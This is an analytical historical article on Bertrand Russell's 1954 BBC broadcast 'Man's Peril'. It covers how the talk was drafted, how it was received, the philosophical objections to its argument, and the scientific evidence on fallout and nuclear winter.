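# Bertrand Russell's "Man's Peril" broadcast of 1954

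## The hydrogen bomb in 1954 and the making of the broadcast

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the radio talk "Man's Peril" on the BBC Home Service on the evening of 23 December 1954. He warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human species, and concluded that mankind had to give up war. People remember the talk for its closing appeal, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", and as the script that Russell reworked into the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955. Eleven scientists and intellectuals signed the manifesto, which led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists.

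### The hydrogen bomb and the Bikini test

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission. Neutrons split the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium, each split frees more neutrons, and the chain reaction runs through the material in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as some 15,000 tons of TNT, or 0.015 megatons. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion as a trigger. The heat and pressure of that explosion force light nuclei, forms of hydrogen, to fuse into heavier ones, and weight for weight fusion yields more energy than fission. The size of a fission bomb is limited because uranium and plutonium have a critical mass, above which a chain reaction starts by itself, so a designer cannot simply add more of them. Fusion fuel has no critical mass and so avoids this limit. Hall (2026), in *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*, compares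 the 20,000 tons of the Nagasaki bomb with the ten million tons that planners expected of a hydrogen bomb, a five-hundredfold increase.

Fallout forms when the fireball touches the ground or the sea. The explosion vaporises soil and water, carries them upward and mixes them with the radioactive fragments of split atoms. As the cloud cools, the mixture condenses into particles. The heavier ones fall downwind within hours, while the finest can stay aloft for months and travel round the world. Fission makes most of this radioactivity. The bomb that alarmed the world in 1954 was exceptionally dirty because it had a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion split more uranium.

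The United States exploded this bomb, code-named Bravo, on 1 March 1954 at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the laboratory's designers expected 6 to 7 megatons but got 15, because they had miscalculated the yield of a new kind of fuel. That is a little more than twice the forecast, but the *Man's Peril* volume of Russell's *Collected Papers*, the scholarly edition of the talk, gives the figure as three times. According to the National Security Archive, the blast equalled 1,000 Hiroshimas and vaporised ten million tons of coral, sand and water. Fallout covered about 7,000 square miles, nearly the area of Wales.

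About five hours after the explosion, radioactive powder began to fall on the atoll of Rongelap. Many of the inhabitants took it for snow, and according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* they played in it and ate it. According to the edition of the talk, more than 200 Marshall Islanders were exposed, and the Americans then moved them off their islands; Brookings cites a later estimate of 665 people overexposed. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 80 miles east of the test, outside the declared danger zone. According to the Nuclear Museum, fallout reached it after an hour and a half and irradiated all 23 of the crew, one of whom died some months later. Japan's government had tons of contaminated fish destroyed. The US Atomic Energy Commission played down the damage and would not disclose what the fallout contained, because its composition might have revealed the bomb's design. The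 commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, hinted in private that the boat was a "Red spy outfit".

Until then most people had thought of the hydrogen bomb as a bigger bomb for destroying cities. Russell included the fishermen in his talk because they had been far from any target.

### Russell's warnings from 1945 to 1954

Russell was 82 in December 1954. He had made his name in mathematical logic, gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War, and won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950. The BBC had chosen him as the first speaker in its annual Reith Lectures.

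Russell had been writing about nuclear weapons since the week of Hiroshima. Three days after the attack, he was writing an essay called *The Atomic Bomb*. Halfway through the manuscript, he interrupted his account of the physics to note that he had just learned of a second bomb, on Nagasaki. The Glasgow paper *Forward* printed the essay on 18 August 1945 as "The Bomb and Civilization". Russell wrote that either everyone would perish or people would "have to acquire some slight degree of common sense". He wanted an international authority to control all uranium and be the only body able to make the bombs. He doubted that Washington or Moscow would accept one, and considered a second-best option in which America used its brief monopoly to force everyone else to disarm. He still expected people to survive the next war, with the large cities destroyed and the rest of the world living in small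 farming communities, as in the Dark Ages.

On 28 November 1945 Russell spoke about nuclear weapons in the House of Lords, where he held a hereditary seat but, according to *Russell in the Lords*, spoke only six times in nearly forty years. According to Hansard (1945), he explained that one could release nuclear energy by breaking up heavy nuclei or by building heavier nuclei out of hydrogen, which happens only at temperatures like those inside the sun. Because an exploding atomic bomb reaches about that temperature, he said, some similar mechanism might "set off this much more violent explosion". American engineers set off such an explosion seven years later. Russell also dismissed paper bans on the bomb, because a state preparing for war would lose more by obeying such a ban than by breaking it, and he suggested that Western scientists confer with Russian ones.

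In his autobiography, quoted in New Humanist's *Russell Remembered* (1972), Russell later complained that the peers had applauded and then "agreed that this was a question for their grandchildren". Hansard partly supports his account. The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, accepted that only the abolition of war would completely remove the danger. He then set aside the hydrogen bomb as a problem he could not help with and turned to "the only immediate danger", the atomic bomb.

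Russell's outlook did not darken steadily between these speeches and 1954. In 1951 he gave six BBC talks called *Living in an Atomic Age*. The National Library of New Zealand's *Living in the Atomic Age* reproduces his foreword, which said that mankind had never had "better ground for cheerfulness". After Bikini he no longer spoke this way. On 13 April 1954 he appeared on the BBC television programme *Panorama* to discuss the hydrogen bomb; ERA's *The Hydrogen Bomb* lists the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the Archbishop of York among the other guests. That summer he contributed to a BBC radio series of ten talks on the bomb. He also published *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, whose last chapter, "Prologue or Epilogue?", already contained the main points of the broadcast.

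### Commissioning and drafting

The talk began as an offer to read that chapter aloud. On 17 July 1954 Russell sent it to Ronald Lewin, a producer on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow network, and proposed adding enough at the beginning to fill thirteen minutes. He wrote that he felt the chapter was "the best that I can do on this stupendous issue". According to the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 67224* (2014), Lewin wrote a note at the top of the letter asking a colleague about a place for something from Russell on this theme. Ten days later he declined the chapter and asked for a new piece for broadcast at the end of the year on the Home Service, which had a far larger audience. Russell replied that he was sorry, but agreed. A further letter in the Russell Archives set a fifteen-minute slot on 2 January 1955.

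Lewin then moved to another post. His successor on the project, Eileen Molony, brought the broadcast forward to 19 December. On 24 November she told Russell that the controller of the Home Service had placed it in a series called "Three Generations". Russell would speak first, followed by the journalist Sally Graves and the runner Roger Bannister. According to the Russell Archives, the draft billing got Russell's age wrong.

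Russell replied on 26 November that he had planned "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and would not take part in a stunt. He added that Molony would "have no difficulty in finding some old man who will do". Within four days she had dropped the series and given him his own broadcast on 23 December. In his autobiography, Russell replaced Bannister with a cheerful footballer whom he said the BBC had wanted him to debate.

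Russell dictated the script to his wife Edith on 3 and 4 December, from an outline of eight points. His autobiography mentions an earlier version that he threw away as "anaemic". The surviving drafts, which the *Man's Peril* volume collates, show him widening the appeal. He first imagined himself in charge of "the Government of India", then changed this to any neutral government. The most famous sentence was originally an appeal from man to men, asking listeners to remember their "manhood", which he replaced with "humanity". He added the prediction of "universal death" from many hydrogen bombs in the margin. He had a sheet of quotations from scientists and retired air marshals to support it, and took the air marshals' words from *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly.

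Russell timed the script at 13 minutes and 20 seconds, a figure preserved in the Russell Archives, and on 16 December he sent Molony an extra page to bring it up to length. On that page he wrote that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", and that people fail to feel the danger because "mankind" is an abstract word. In the typescript he went on to tell listeners that they and those they loved might soon die in agony, but that sentence is struck out in the BBC's transcript.

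### Broadcast and reception

Russell spoke straight after the nine o'clock news, which guaranteed him a large audience, estimated at between six and seven million. The BBC billed the talk as "The Hydrogen Bomb and the Peril to Mankind". *The Listener* first printed it a week later, on 30 December, as "Man's Peril from the Hydrogen Bomb". Some later texts confuse the two dates. For example, the website Speakola, which carries the talk as *Shall we choose death?*, dates the broadcast to 30 December. Russell shortened the title to "Man's Peril" when he reprinted the piece in *Portraits from Memory* in 1956.

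Ludovic Kennedy reviewed the broadcast in The Spectator's *Television and Radio* (1954) on 31 December. He found it "infinitely more disturbing than *1984*" and doubted that the BBC had scheduled it for the day before Christmas Eve by accident. He objected that even if governments destroyed every weapon down to the last grenade, millions of able-bodied men could still strangle and throw stones. Only a world government could keep them in order, he argued, and the western democracies had not managed to unite even among themselves. Kennedy was responding to Russell's remark on national sovereignty, which was on the page Russell had added to lengthen the talk. He did not discuss the talk's practical proposal for a commission of experts from neutral countries to report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do.

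British and American newspapers ran editorials on the talk, the Quakers' Friends Peace Committee issued it as a leaflet, and the BBC repeated it on its General Overseas Service. Russell told his cousin Flora in January that it had brought "an avalanche of letters, mostly sympathetic". The editors of his papers say the volume of this mail persuaded him to go further.

### The government and the BBC

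The same editors report that the BBC became more wary of Russell after the talk. In the same weeks, the government was separately putting pressure on the BBC over programmes about hydrogen bombs. Goodwin (2005) reconstructed this pressure from BBC and government files in *Low Conspiracy?*. A radio producer, Nesta Pain, had been planning an hour-long feature on the bomb since the summer and had written to nuclear scientists for advice. Ministers heard about the feature as they were preparing to announce that Britain would build its own hydrogen bombs. On 18 December 1954, five days before Russell spoke, the Postmaster General, Lord De La Warr, asked the BBC to let him see in advance the script of any programme with information about atomic or thermonuclear weapons.

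Read literally, the request covered Russell's script too. But the chairman of the BBC, Sir Alexander Cadogan, was abroad, his staff sent a holding reply, and the talk went ahead. The talk cannot have provoked the letter, which came before it. It is harder to say whether the talk hardened ministers' attitudes afterwards. De La Warr met the heads of the BBC on 7 January, two weeks after millions had heard Russell. BBC News' *Churchill 'ban' on BBC nuclear programmes* (1999) quotes him from the minutes of a meeting with them as finding it "very frightening" that someone could speak on the H-bomb without a script. Neither account connects the pressure with Russell's talk.

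On 24 January 1955 Cadogan sent De La Warr a stiff defence of the BBC's independence, but the same day the BBC's management decided to broadcast nothing about atomic weapons for the time being. On 15 February Cadogan agreed with the Minister of Defence, Harold Macmillan, to keep in close touch informally. Macmillan feared that people who learned how terrible the bomb was would see no point in civil defence. Officials took a similar view in the secret Strath Report of that winter, which estimated that ten hydrogen bombs on Britain would kill 12 million people. The National Archives' *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb* prints an extract in which they advised against stressing the dangers to the public before the government could offer protection.

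The Russell Archives show that on 11 February, less than three weeks after the January halt, a BBC producer confirmed Russell for a discussion of the H-bomb and world politics. In June the BBC booked him for another with Sir John Slessor, one of the air marshals he had quoted. The Independent's *Churchill imposed nuclear ban on BBC* describes the outcome as a de facto ban on in-depth programmes that lasted into the 1960s, which is too strong in Russell's case. In a paper of 28 February, the BBC's director-general, Sir Ian Jacob, allowed argument over whether Britain should make the bomb but raised doubts about programmes on the symptoms of fallout and harmful levels of radioactivity.

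The BBC applied that distinction in August 1955, when *Panorama* marked ten years since Hiroshima. Russell appeared on the programme, and Rotblat had prepared a talk in which he explained that one Bikini-sized explosion over London, with a south-west wind, would carry fallout as far as Manchester and Liverpool. The BBC told Rotblat to leave out fallout radiation altogether, and he withdrew. An astronomer from Greenwich replaced him and gave the latest news on spaceships and satellites.

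## Russell's argument and the objections to it

Russell mixed argument with appeal in the talk, but the text in *Man's Peril* comes apart into six steps:

1. In another world war, the great powers would use hydrogen bombs.
2. Such a war might end the human species.
3. A peacetime agreement not to use the bombs would not prevent this, because both sides would start making them as soon as war broke out.
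4. Mankind must therefore give up war itself, and not only one weapon.
5. Neither bloc can propose this first, because the other would treat the proposal as weakness.
6. Neutral countries must therefore propose it to both. They should begin by appointing a commission of experts on the effects of a hydrogen-bomb war, and ask every great power to accept or dispute its report.

Russell had dismissed paper bans on nuclear weapons in the House of Lords in 1945. In 1954 he explained that if only one side made the bombs, it would "inevitably be victorious". A government at war would therefore want them whatever its enemy did, either to win or to avoid losing. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a war with hydrogen bombs might kill everyone. A government that believed the claim and knew its enemy had the bombs would have less to fear from defeat than from a war in which both sides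 used them. A ban is bound to fail only if governments do not believe in the danger or would rather perish than lose. Russell thought that even many men in authority had not yet grasped the danger.

Russell was also inconsistent about how likely extinction was. He said that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs "quite likely" to end the human race, and soon afterwards that they thought it possible. His conclusion still follows from the weaker claim, but only if the loss from human extinction would far outweigh anything that could be gained by winning a war.

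### Speaking for the species

Russell began by saying that he spoke not as a Briton, a European or a member of a Western democracy, but as "a member of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". He spoke this way because an argument from Western interests would have given a Soviet listener no reason to agree, and he had resolved in his outline to say only what "should appeal equally to all". He told listeners that his feelings about the Cold War were not neutral and that he did not want peace through "an abject submission of the West". But he argued that neither Communists nor anti-Communists could achieve anything they wanted if no one was left alive.

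Russell then called the destruction of London, New York and Moscow "one of the minor disasters", because the world might recover from it in a few centuries. He contrasted this with human extinction, from which no recovery would be possible.

Russell gave two reasons why human survival mattered. First, humans had existed for a million years at most, and in the last 6,000 they had achieved something new in the known universe. They were the first to understand the sun and stars, and in art, literature and religion some had shown "a sublimity of feeling which makes the species worth preserving". Second, he expected that if people allowed themselves to survive, their later triumphs would "exceed immeasurably the triumphs of the past". He also counted animals, which nobody could accuse of taking sides, among the victims.

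Thirty years later the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He expected most people to disagree, but he argued that survivors could rebuild, that the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that the few thousand years of civilisation so far might be a tiny fraction of its whole history.

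Russell's example does not isolate this point as Parfit's does. London, New York and Moscow together held about 20 million people in 1954, less than 1% of mankind, so even someone who only counts the dead will agree that losing everyone is far worse. Russell's own reason, however, was the same as Parfit's, that mankind might recover from the smaller loss but could not recover from extinction. Both men assumed that the future would be good on the whole, and Russell offered little support for this beyond the record of the past.

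### The duellists and the neutrals

Russell used a comparison with duelling to explain why governments that feared war could not simply agree to avoid it. He said that both men in a duel must often have dreaded death and wanted to settle, but neither could say so without looking like a coward.

Offering to settle creates a signalling problem. A government may make the offer because it thinks war would ruin everybody, or because it is weak and will yield more under pressure. Its rival cannot tell which, and if it guesses weakness it will raise its demands. A government that foresees this keeps quiet about settling and continues to warn that it will not tolerate certain provocations. The rival hears only the threat, so both may want a settlement without either learning that the other does.

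A friend of both duellists can break the silence by proposing terms. His proposal reveals nothing about either man's courage, and both can accept at the same moment, so neither gives way to the other. Russell thought that neutral governments could do the same for the two blocs, because nobody could accuse them of "appeasement". Russell had made that charge himself. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher Blitz quotes a 1946 article in which Russell regretted having supported appeasement before the Second World War and wrote that giving way encouraged "continually greater demands".

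Neutral countries also had a motive, since fallout would not stop at their borders. Russell said that if he governed a neutral country, he would think it his "paramount duty" to ensure that it continued to have inhabitants. He had first thought of India, the largest neutral country, whose government he knew well.

The expert commission, made up only of neutrals, was likewise meant to let a government admit, by accepting its report, that a world war would serve no purpose, without being the first to plead for peace. India could not take up the idea, and Russell soon turned to a declaration by scientists instead.

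Russell called the comparison with duellists "an exact analogy", which is too strong. Two duellists who make up have ended their quarrel, but states that settle still have their armies and can go back on their word. A mediator who starts talks between them cannot make them keep a promise. Russell touched on this when he said that abolishing war would require limits on national sovereignty, but he did not say who would enforce them. The great powers might also fully accept the commission's report and still threaten each other, believing that the certainty of ruin would keep the peace.

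### Deterrence and the choices in between

Two of the military men whom Russell quoted in the talk agreed with him that a world war would be suicidal, but concluded that for this reason nobody would start one. Russell did not tell his listeners that they held this view. He quoted Sir John Slessor, who had until recently been head of the Royal Air Force, as saying "What we have got to abolish is war." According to the notes in *Man's Peril*, Slessor said this in a BBC talk that *The Listener* printed as "The Hydrogen Bomb as a Deterrent". On *Panorama* in April 1954, with Russell among the guests, Slessor had called the weapons "a reason for real hope and encouragement". Air Chief Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, whom Russell quoted on the danger of total destruction, thought the hydrogen bomb might bring "the chance of perpetual peace in the future".

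The case for deterrence has an advantage over Russell's. Deterrence requires each rival to believe that attacking would bring its own destruction, but it does not require rivals to trust each other or surrender any sovereignty. Russell conceded part of this reasoning when he said that a government that promised never to go to war would be at the mercy of its opponent.

The standard reply to the argument from deterrence is that deterrence must never fail. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, it is about 90%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true one, but any constant risk, however small, makes war nearly certain over a long enough period.

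By the same calculation, if the yearly risk begins at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 18%. The long-term risk therefore depends on whether governments can keep reducing the danger. Russell's own remedy, the renunciation of war, would also have to last for ever, because people would still know how to build hydrogen bombs and, on his account, would build them as soon as a war began.

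Russell's best-known question, "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?", leaves no room for gradual improvement. His objection to bans applies to promises about what states will do once they are fighting, not to agreements that make a war less likely to start, such as limits on the number of weapons or inspections that make a surprise attack harder. Nor did he discuss limited war, although the Korean War had ended only the year before and the United States had fought it without using its atomic bombs. Slessor supported Russell here, since he thought that a world war could not be limited and that both sides would certainly use hydrogen bombs in it, but his judgement was about world wars. On this view, a small war is dangerous because it may grow into a large one, so the danger depends on how likely that is.

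Russell's practical proposals were more modest than his question implies. He hoped for "an agreement making war improbable", and for the great powers to recognise that a *world* war could no longer serve them. On this reading, abolishing war is a distant aim and arms control is a step towards it.

### Threatening the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1948

While only the United States had the atomic bomb, Russell wanted the West to threaten the kind of war he condemned in 1954. On 20 October 1945, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation of states that would control all major weapons. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after being given time to think, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Russell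 pressed for threats to make the Soviet Union accept it.

In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) sorted more than a dozen of Russell's public statements by what Russell recommended and what he expected to happen, and found none that called for an attack regardless of what the Soviet Union did. From 1945 to 1947, Russell wanted the West to fight unless the Russians accepted international control, and thought they probably would. In December 1947, for example, he told the Royal Empire Society that the West should offer Russia an alliance or war, and said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

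Russell's confidence faded after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In March he again recommended a threat but gave "no opinion" on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". He expected such a war to leave western Europe lost to civilisation for centuries, but added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worthwhile."

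The best-known episode is weaker evidence. On 20 November 1948, at Westminster School in London, someone asked Russell about Britain's chances in another war. He replied that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy there were three possibilities: war before Russia had the atomic bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said that the choice between the other two seemed clear. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered this as a call for a nuclear attack. Blitz answers that Russell's statement was conditional, and that earlier in the talk he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win.

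Russell spent the next twenty years explaining himself, with declining accuracy:

| Year | What Russell said about his earlier position |
|---|---|
| 1948 | He had not urged immediate war, only readiness to use force |
| 1951 | He had once hoped that threats might make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan |
| 1953 | The story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention" |
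| 1959 | It was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and he did not repent |
| 1969 | He had suggested the threat in 1948, in a letter and a speech, and had then forgotten it |

According to Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*, Russell's explanations did not satisfy the Cambridge University Labour Club, which voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his statements on preventive war as incompatible with his presidency of the club. In his Nobel lecture the following month, Russell proposed that anyone who advocated such a war should spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks.

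The account in Russell's 1969 autobiography is wrong. He had made the suggestion in public for years before 1948, and had admitted it in print in 1951. His biographer Ronald Clark concluded that he was covering up. Perkins argues that the early denials were true in the narrow sense that Russell had never urged an unprovoked attack, but that the letter to Marseille embarrassed him. When Marseille published it in October 1954, two months before the broadcast, Russell responded as though he had expected the Russians to give in, although he had written the opposite in the letter. Blitz blames confusion and exasperation after years of hostile questions, but Perkins's explanation fits that response better.

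Scholars also disagree about what to call the policy. Blitz refuses to call it preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, but who is not arguing for an execution. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, but later wrote in a reply to Blitz that he did not much care about the label.

Lackey (1996) argues in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that making a threat of war conditional does not excuse it. In his example, a man who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress is wicked however rarely girls wear them. Lackey also argues that Russell had almost no information about how Stalin would respond, and that a threat would have worked only if Stalin thought it serious, so the West would have had to choose between useless bluffs and "murderous commitments". He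 adds that defenders of nuclear deterrence later used the same excuse, saying that they would probably never have to carry out their threats.

Lackey's example shows that a murderous intention is not innocent just because the chance of acting on it is small. It settles less about a threat meant to prevent a greater number of deaths, because the likely results of such a threat must also be considered. Russell was careless about those results. In a 1947 article that Blitz quotes, the American diplomat George Kennan had warned that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to yield even when yielding was sensible. Russell never answered Kennan. Yet his duellists of 1954 are in the same position, and the comparison counts against the policy he had recommended in 1947.

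Russell changed his mind mainly because of the hydrogen bomb. According to Blitz, he had supported developing it as a deterrent until the tests of 1954. He still reasoned in much the same way, by listing the possible outcomes and choosing the least bad. In 1948 he had thought that civilisation could survive a war and recover. Once he believed that a war might leave no survivors, he concluded that no political gain could justify it.

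### Sidney Hook and the value of survival

The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked this last step. In April 1958 he published "Foreign Policy for Survival" in *The New Leader*, an anti-Communist weekly, and he and Russell exchanged articles there until July. By then Russell held that even submission to the Soviet Union would be better than a nuclear war, although he still hoped to avoid both through disarmament.

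Hook (1962) objected that survival is not the only thing of value. He asked why anyone should have died fighting Hitler if fear of a horrible death is a good enough reason to give in to a tyrant. If people want "survival on any terms", he wrote, they cannot care whether a war is just. He also thought Russell had posed a false choice. In his view, the balance of terror could continue until both sides disarmed under inspection, and there would be no all-out war while the West stayed strong.

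In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell wrote that Hook thought it would be better for the human race to end than for Russia to rule it. This simplifies Hook's position in 1962, when he defended running a risk of war but expected to avoid one. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that it might be far better than the past as long as people survive. He cited Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, one horrible and the other admirable, who ruled only a generation apart. He admitted that Hook could have given plenty of counterexamples, and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument".

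*To the Summit—Reluctantly*, published in the American ethics and foreign affairs journal *Worldview*, attributes a stronger reply to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. The soldiers who died fighting Hitler expected other people to live on in freedom, but after an extinction there would be nobody to enjoy what they had defended.

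Hook's best answer is that a tyranny might last indefinitely. He argued that nobody could overthrow a Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons, because it could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. There might never be a Kublai Khan. The Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, but it had powerful foreign rivals to the end, so its fall does not show that a world dictatorship would fall too. Extinction is certainly permanent, while tyranny might end, which favours Russell if the two are equally likely. But Hook believed that war was unlikely if the West stayed well armed and that conquest was almost certain if it disarmed.

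## The evidence that a hydrogen-bomb war could end the species

Russell and Hook argued about whether anything was worth the risk of human extinction. Whether a hydrogen-bomb war carried that risk was a scientific question, and by December 1954 scientists had published very little about it.

### Russell's experts

Russell quoted three men, none of them a specialist in fallout. Two of them, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, were retired air marshals and experts on bombing. Slessor called a world war "general suicide", which could mean only the ruin of every country that fought it. Joubert wrote of "the possibility of total destruction". The third, Lord Adrian, was president of both the Royal Society and the British Association and had won his Nobel Prize for work on nerves. He came closest to describing how everyone might die, warning that repeated explosions might raise radioactivity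 to a level "which no one can tolerate or escape".

According to the notes in *Man's Peril*, Russell's sheet of quotations also included one from Otto Frisch, a Cambridge physicist who had helped to explain nuclear fission in 1939. Frisch thought that exploding many hydrogen bombs in a major war might contaminate the atmosphere "to the point where it becomes harmful to living organisms". Russell left this quotation out of the broadcast. Frisch knew more nuclear physics than the other three, but his forecast was milder than Adrian's, since harmful radiation need not be fatal.

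All four men were describing possibilities, so their statements support Russell's remark that the experts thought the worst results possible, but not his earlier claim that the best authorities were "unanimous" in thinking extinction "quite likely".

Russell added that the men who knew most were "most gloomy". This would be some evidence if he had established who knew most before asking how gloomy they were, but he did not explain how he had judged their knowledge. In a draft he then said that people who still thought in terms of Hiroshima were "clearly not abreast of modern inventiveness and technique". He may therefore have meant only that people who understood the new bomb feared it more. That is believable, but it is a much weaker claim than that they expected extinction.

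The people who knew most about fallout worked for governments, which kept their figures secret. On 17 December 1954, six days before the broadcast, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that his staff were studying fallout and that he hoped to publish something later.

### The bomb 25,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's

Russell told listeners "on very good authority" that a bomb could now be 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Estimates of the Hiroshima bomb's yield range from 0.015 to 0.02 megatons, so he was describing a weapon of 375 to 500 megatons. The Bikini test released 15 megatons, and the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested on 30 October 1961, released about 50.

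In the Manifesto Russell changed the figure to 2,500. The American physicist Ralph Lapp had observed in May 1954 that bombs above 50 megatons, or 2,500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, would bring diminishing returns. The edited volume *Man's Peril* suggests that the earlier, larger figure may reflect speculation that hydrogen bombs had no upper limit. An extra zero added by mistake would be a simpler explanation, though this is a guess.

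The diminishing returns follow from a rule in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, the Atomic Energy Commission report that Strauss (1955) released. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so the area within that distance grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with ten times the energy affects about 4.6 times the area, whereas ten separate bombs of the original size affect ten times as much. A 20,000-ton bomb wrecks houses out to a little over a mile. By this rule, a bomb 2,500 times as powerful wrecks them out to about 14 miles, and one 25,000 times as powerful out to about 29.

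The error does not matter much to Russell's argument. Even the larger bomb could destroy only one region by blast, so extinction would have to come from something that spread round the world, which Russell thought would be fallout.

### How far fallout can kill

Fallout kills mainly through gamma rays, which pass through the body and damage its cells. They do the most damage to the fast-dividing cells of the bone marrow and gut, and a victim may die of infection or bleeding within weeks. Scientists in 1955 measured exposure in roentgens (r).

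Sir John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's nuclear research laboratory at Harwell, explained how quickly the danger fades. According to Cockcroft (1955), in *Radiological Hazards*, the radiation becomes 50 times weaker between one hour and one day after the explosion. It weakens by a further factor of 20 by the tenth day and 10 by the hundredth, or 10,000 in all. The dose also falls with distance. The American figures for the Bikini test assume that people stayed in the open for 36 hours:

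| Distance downwind | Dose in 36 hours | People whose lives were in serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| 110 miles | 2,000 r | Nearly all |
| 160 miles | 500 r | About half |
| 190 miles | 300 r | 5 to 10% |

Strauss's staff thought deaths were unlikely beyond 220 miles. They had calculated part of the fallout pattern rather than measured it, because the wind shifted and the fallout missed their measuring rafts. The dose of 2,000 r was for one part of Rongelap atoll, and the islanders lived on another part and received far less.

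Shelter greatly reduces exposure to radiation. Cockcroft reported that a brick house cuts it by a factor of at least 20, and Americans put the figure at 5,000 for a cellar under three feet of earth. But people could not come out for long, because 36% of the total dose is still to come a week after the explosion. In a place where someone in the open would eventually receive 1,000 r, a person who sheltered for a week and then went out for eight hours a day could still receive 120 r.

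The finest particles, which make up global fallout, take several years to come down. By then most of their radioactivity has decayed, and the wind has spread the rest over a hemisphere. Cockcroft estimated that all the bombs exploded so far would give someone living outdoors in Britain 0.03 roentgens (r). Natural sources give a person about 3 r in thirty years. For a war with 1,000 times as many hydrogen bombs, which he thought very unlikely, he scaled his estimate up to about 25 r. That was twice the limit of 12.5 r per generation that he derived from the work of the geneticist H. J. Muller, but only a twentieth of the dose that threatened half the people exposed to it at Bikini.

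Cockcroft worked for a government that was building its own hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to reassure people. He also counted only gamma rays from outside the body and left out strontium-90, which enters food and lodges in bone. But his estimate would have to be far too low for fallout to kill everyone, because the body can repair much of the damage from a dose spread over years. Cockcroft also rejected the "cobalt bomb", a hydrogen bomb with added cobalt that many people believed could poison the whole earth, saying it offered "no advantages to a lunatic designer".

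### What officials expected

The secret Strath Report of March 1955 gave a far grimmer picture of a single country under attack. It assumed that ten Soviet bombs of ten megatons each would fall without warning, mainly on cities. According to Hall, it predicted 12 million deaths and four million serious injuries, together nearly a third of the population. Blast and heat would cause more than nine million of the deaths, and fallout fewer than three million. In the worst areas "the household would become the unit of survival", and local government might collapse.

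Senior officials endorsed the findings. In *The Defence Implications of Fall-out from a Hydrogen Bomb*, the cabinet secretary, Norman Brook (1955), concluded that Britain could no longer serve as a main supply base in a world war. He wanted the government to store food and oil around the country, since survivors might have nothing else for some time. These plans were for a ruined country with nearly 40 million survivors. Strath's group thought a slow recovery was possible and did not consider what a wider war would do to mankind.

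The US National Academy of Sciences examined that question in 1975, in *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations*. The report assumed a war of 10,000 megatons and concluded that the human species would probably survive. It rated damage to the ozone layer as a greater concern than fallout, because nitrogen oxides from the fireballs might destroy 30 to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere and let in more ultraviolet light.

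### From fallout to nuclear winter

None of these studies allowed for the smoke from burning cities. Cockcroft had considered whether the soil thrown up by hydrogen bombs might dim the sun. He argued that the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 had reduced sunlight by 10% without affecting the weather, so the effect of the bombs must be "extremely small". Climate scientists now think Krakatoa cooled the earth for several years. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) used eruptions as examples of how particles in the air can ruin harvests.

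In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war would make. The next year a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan modelled the effect and called it nuclear winter. It has four stages:

1. The heat of the explosions sets cities alight, and separate fires merge into firestorms that carry black soot high into the air.
2. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises further and takes the soot into the stratosphere.
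3. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it spreads round the world and stays for years.
4. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier, and crops fail.

Nuclear winter supports Russell's claim about neutral countries better than fallout did. Radioactivity weakens as it travels, but soot can cause famine on a continent where no bomb has fallen. The number of burning cities also matters more to nuclear winter than the size of the bombs. The smallest war that climate scientists usually model involves 100 Hiroshima-type bombs, which together release 1.5 megatons, a tenth of the energy of the Bikini test.

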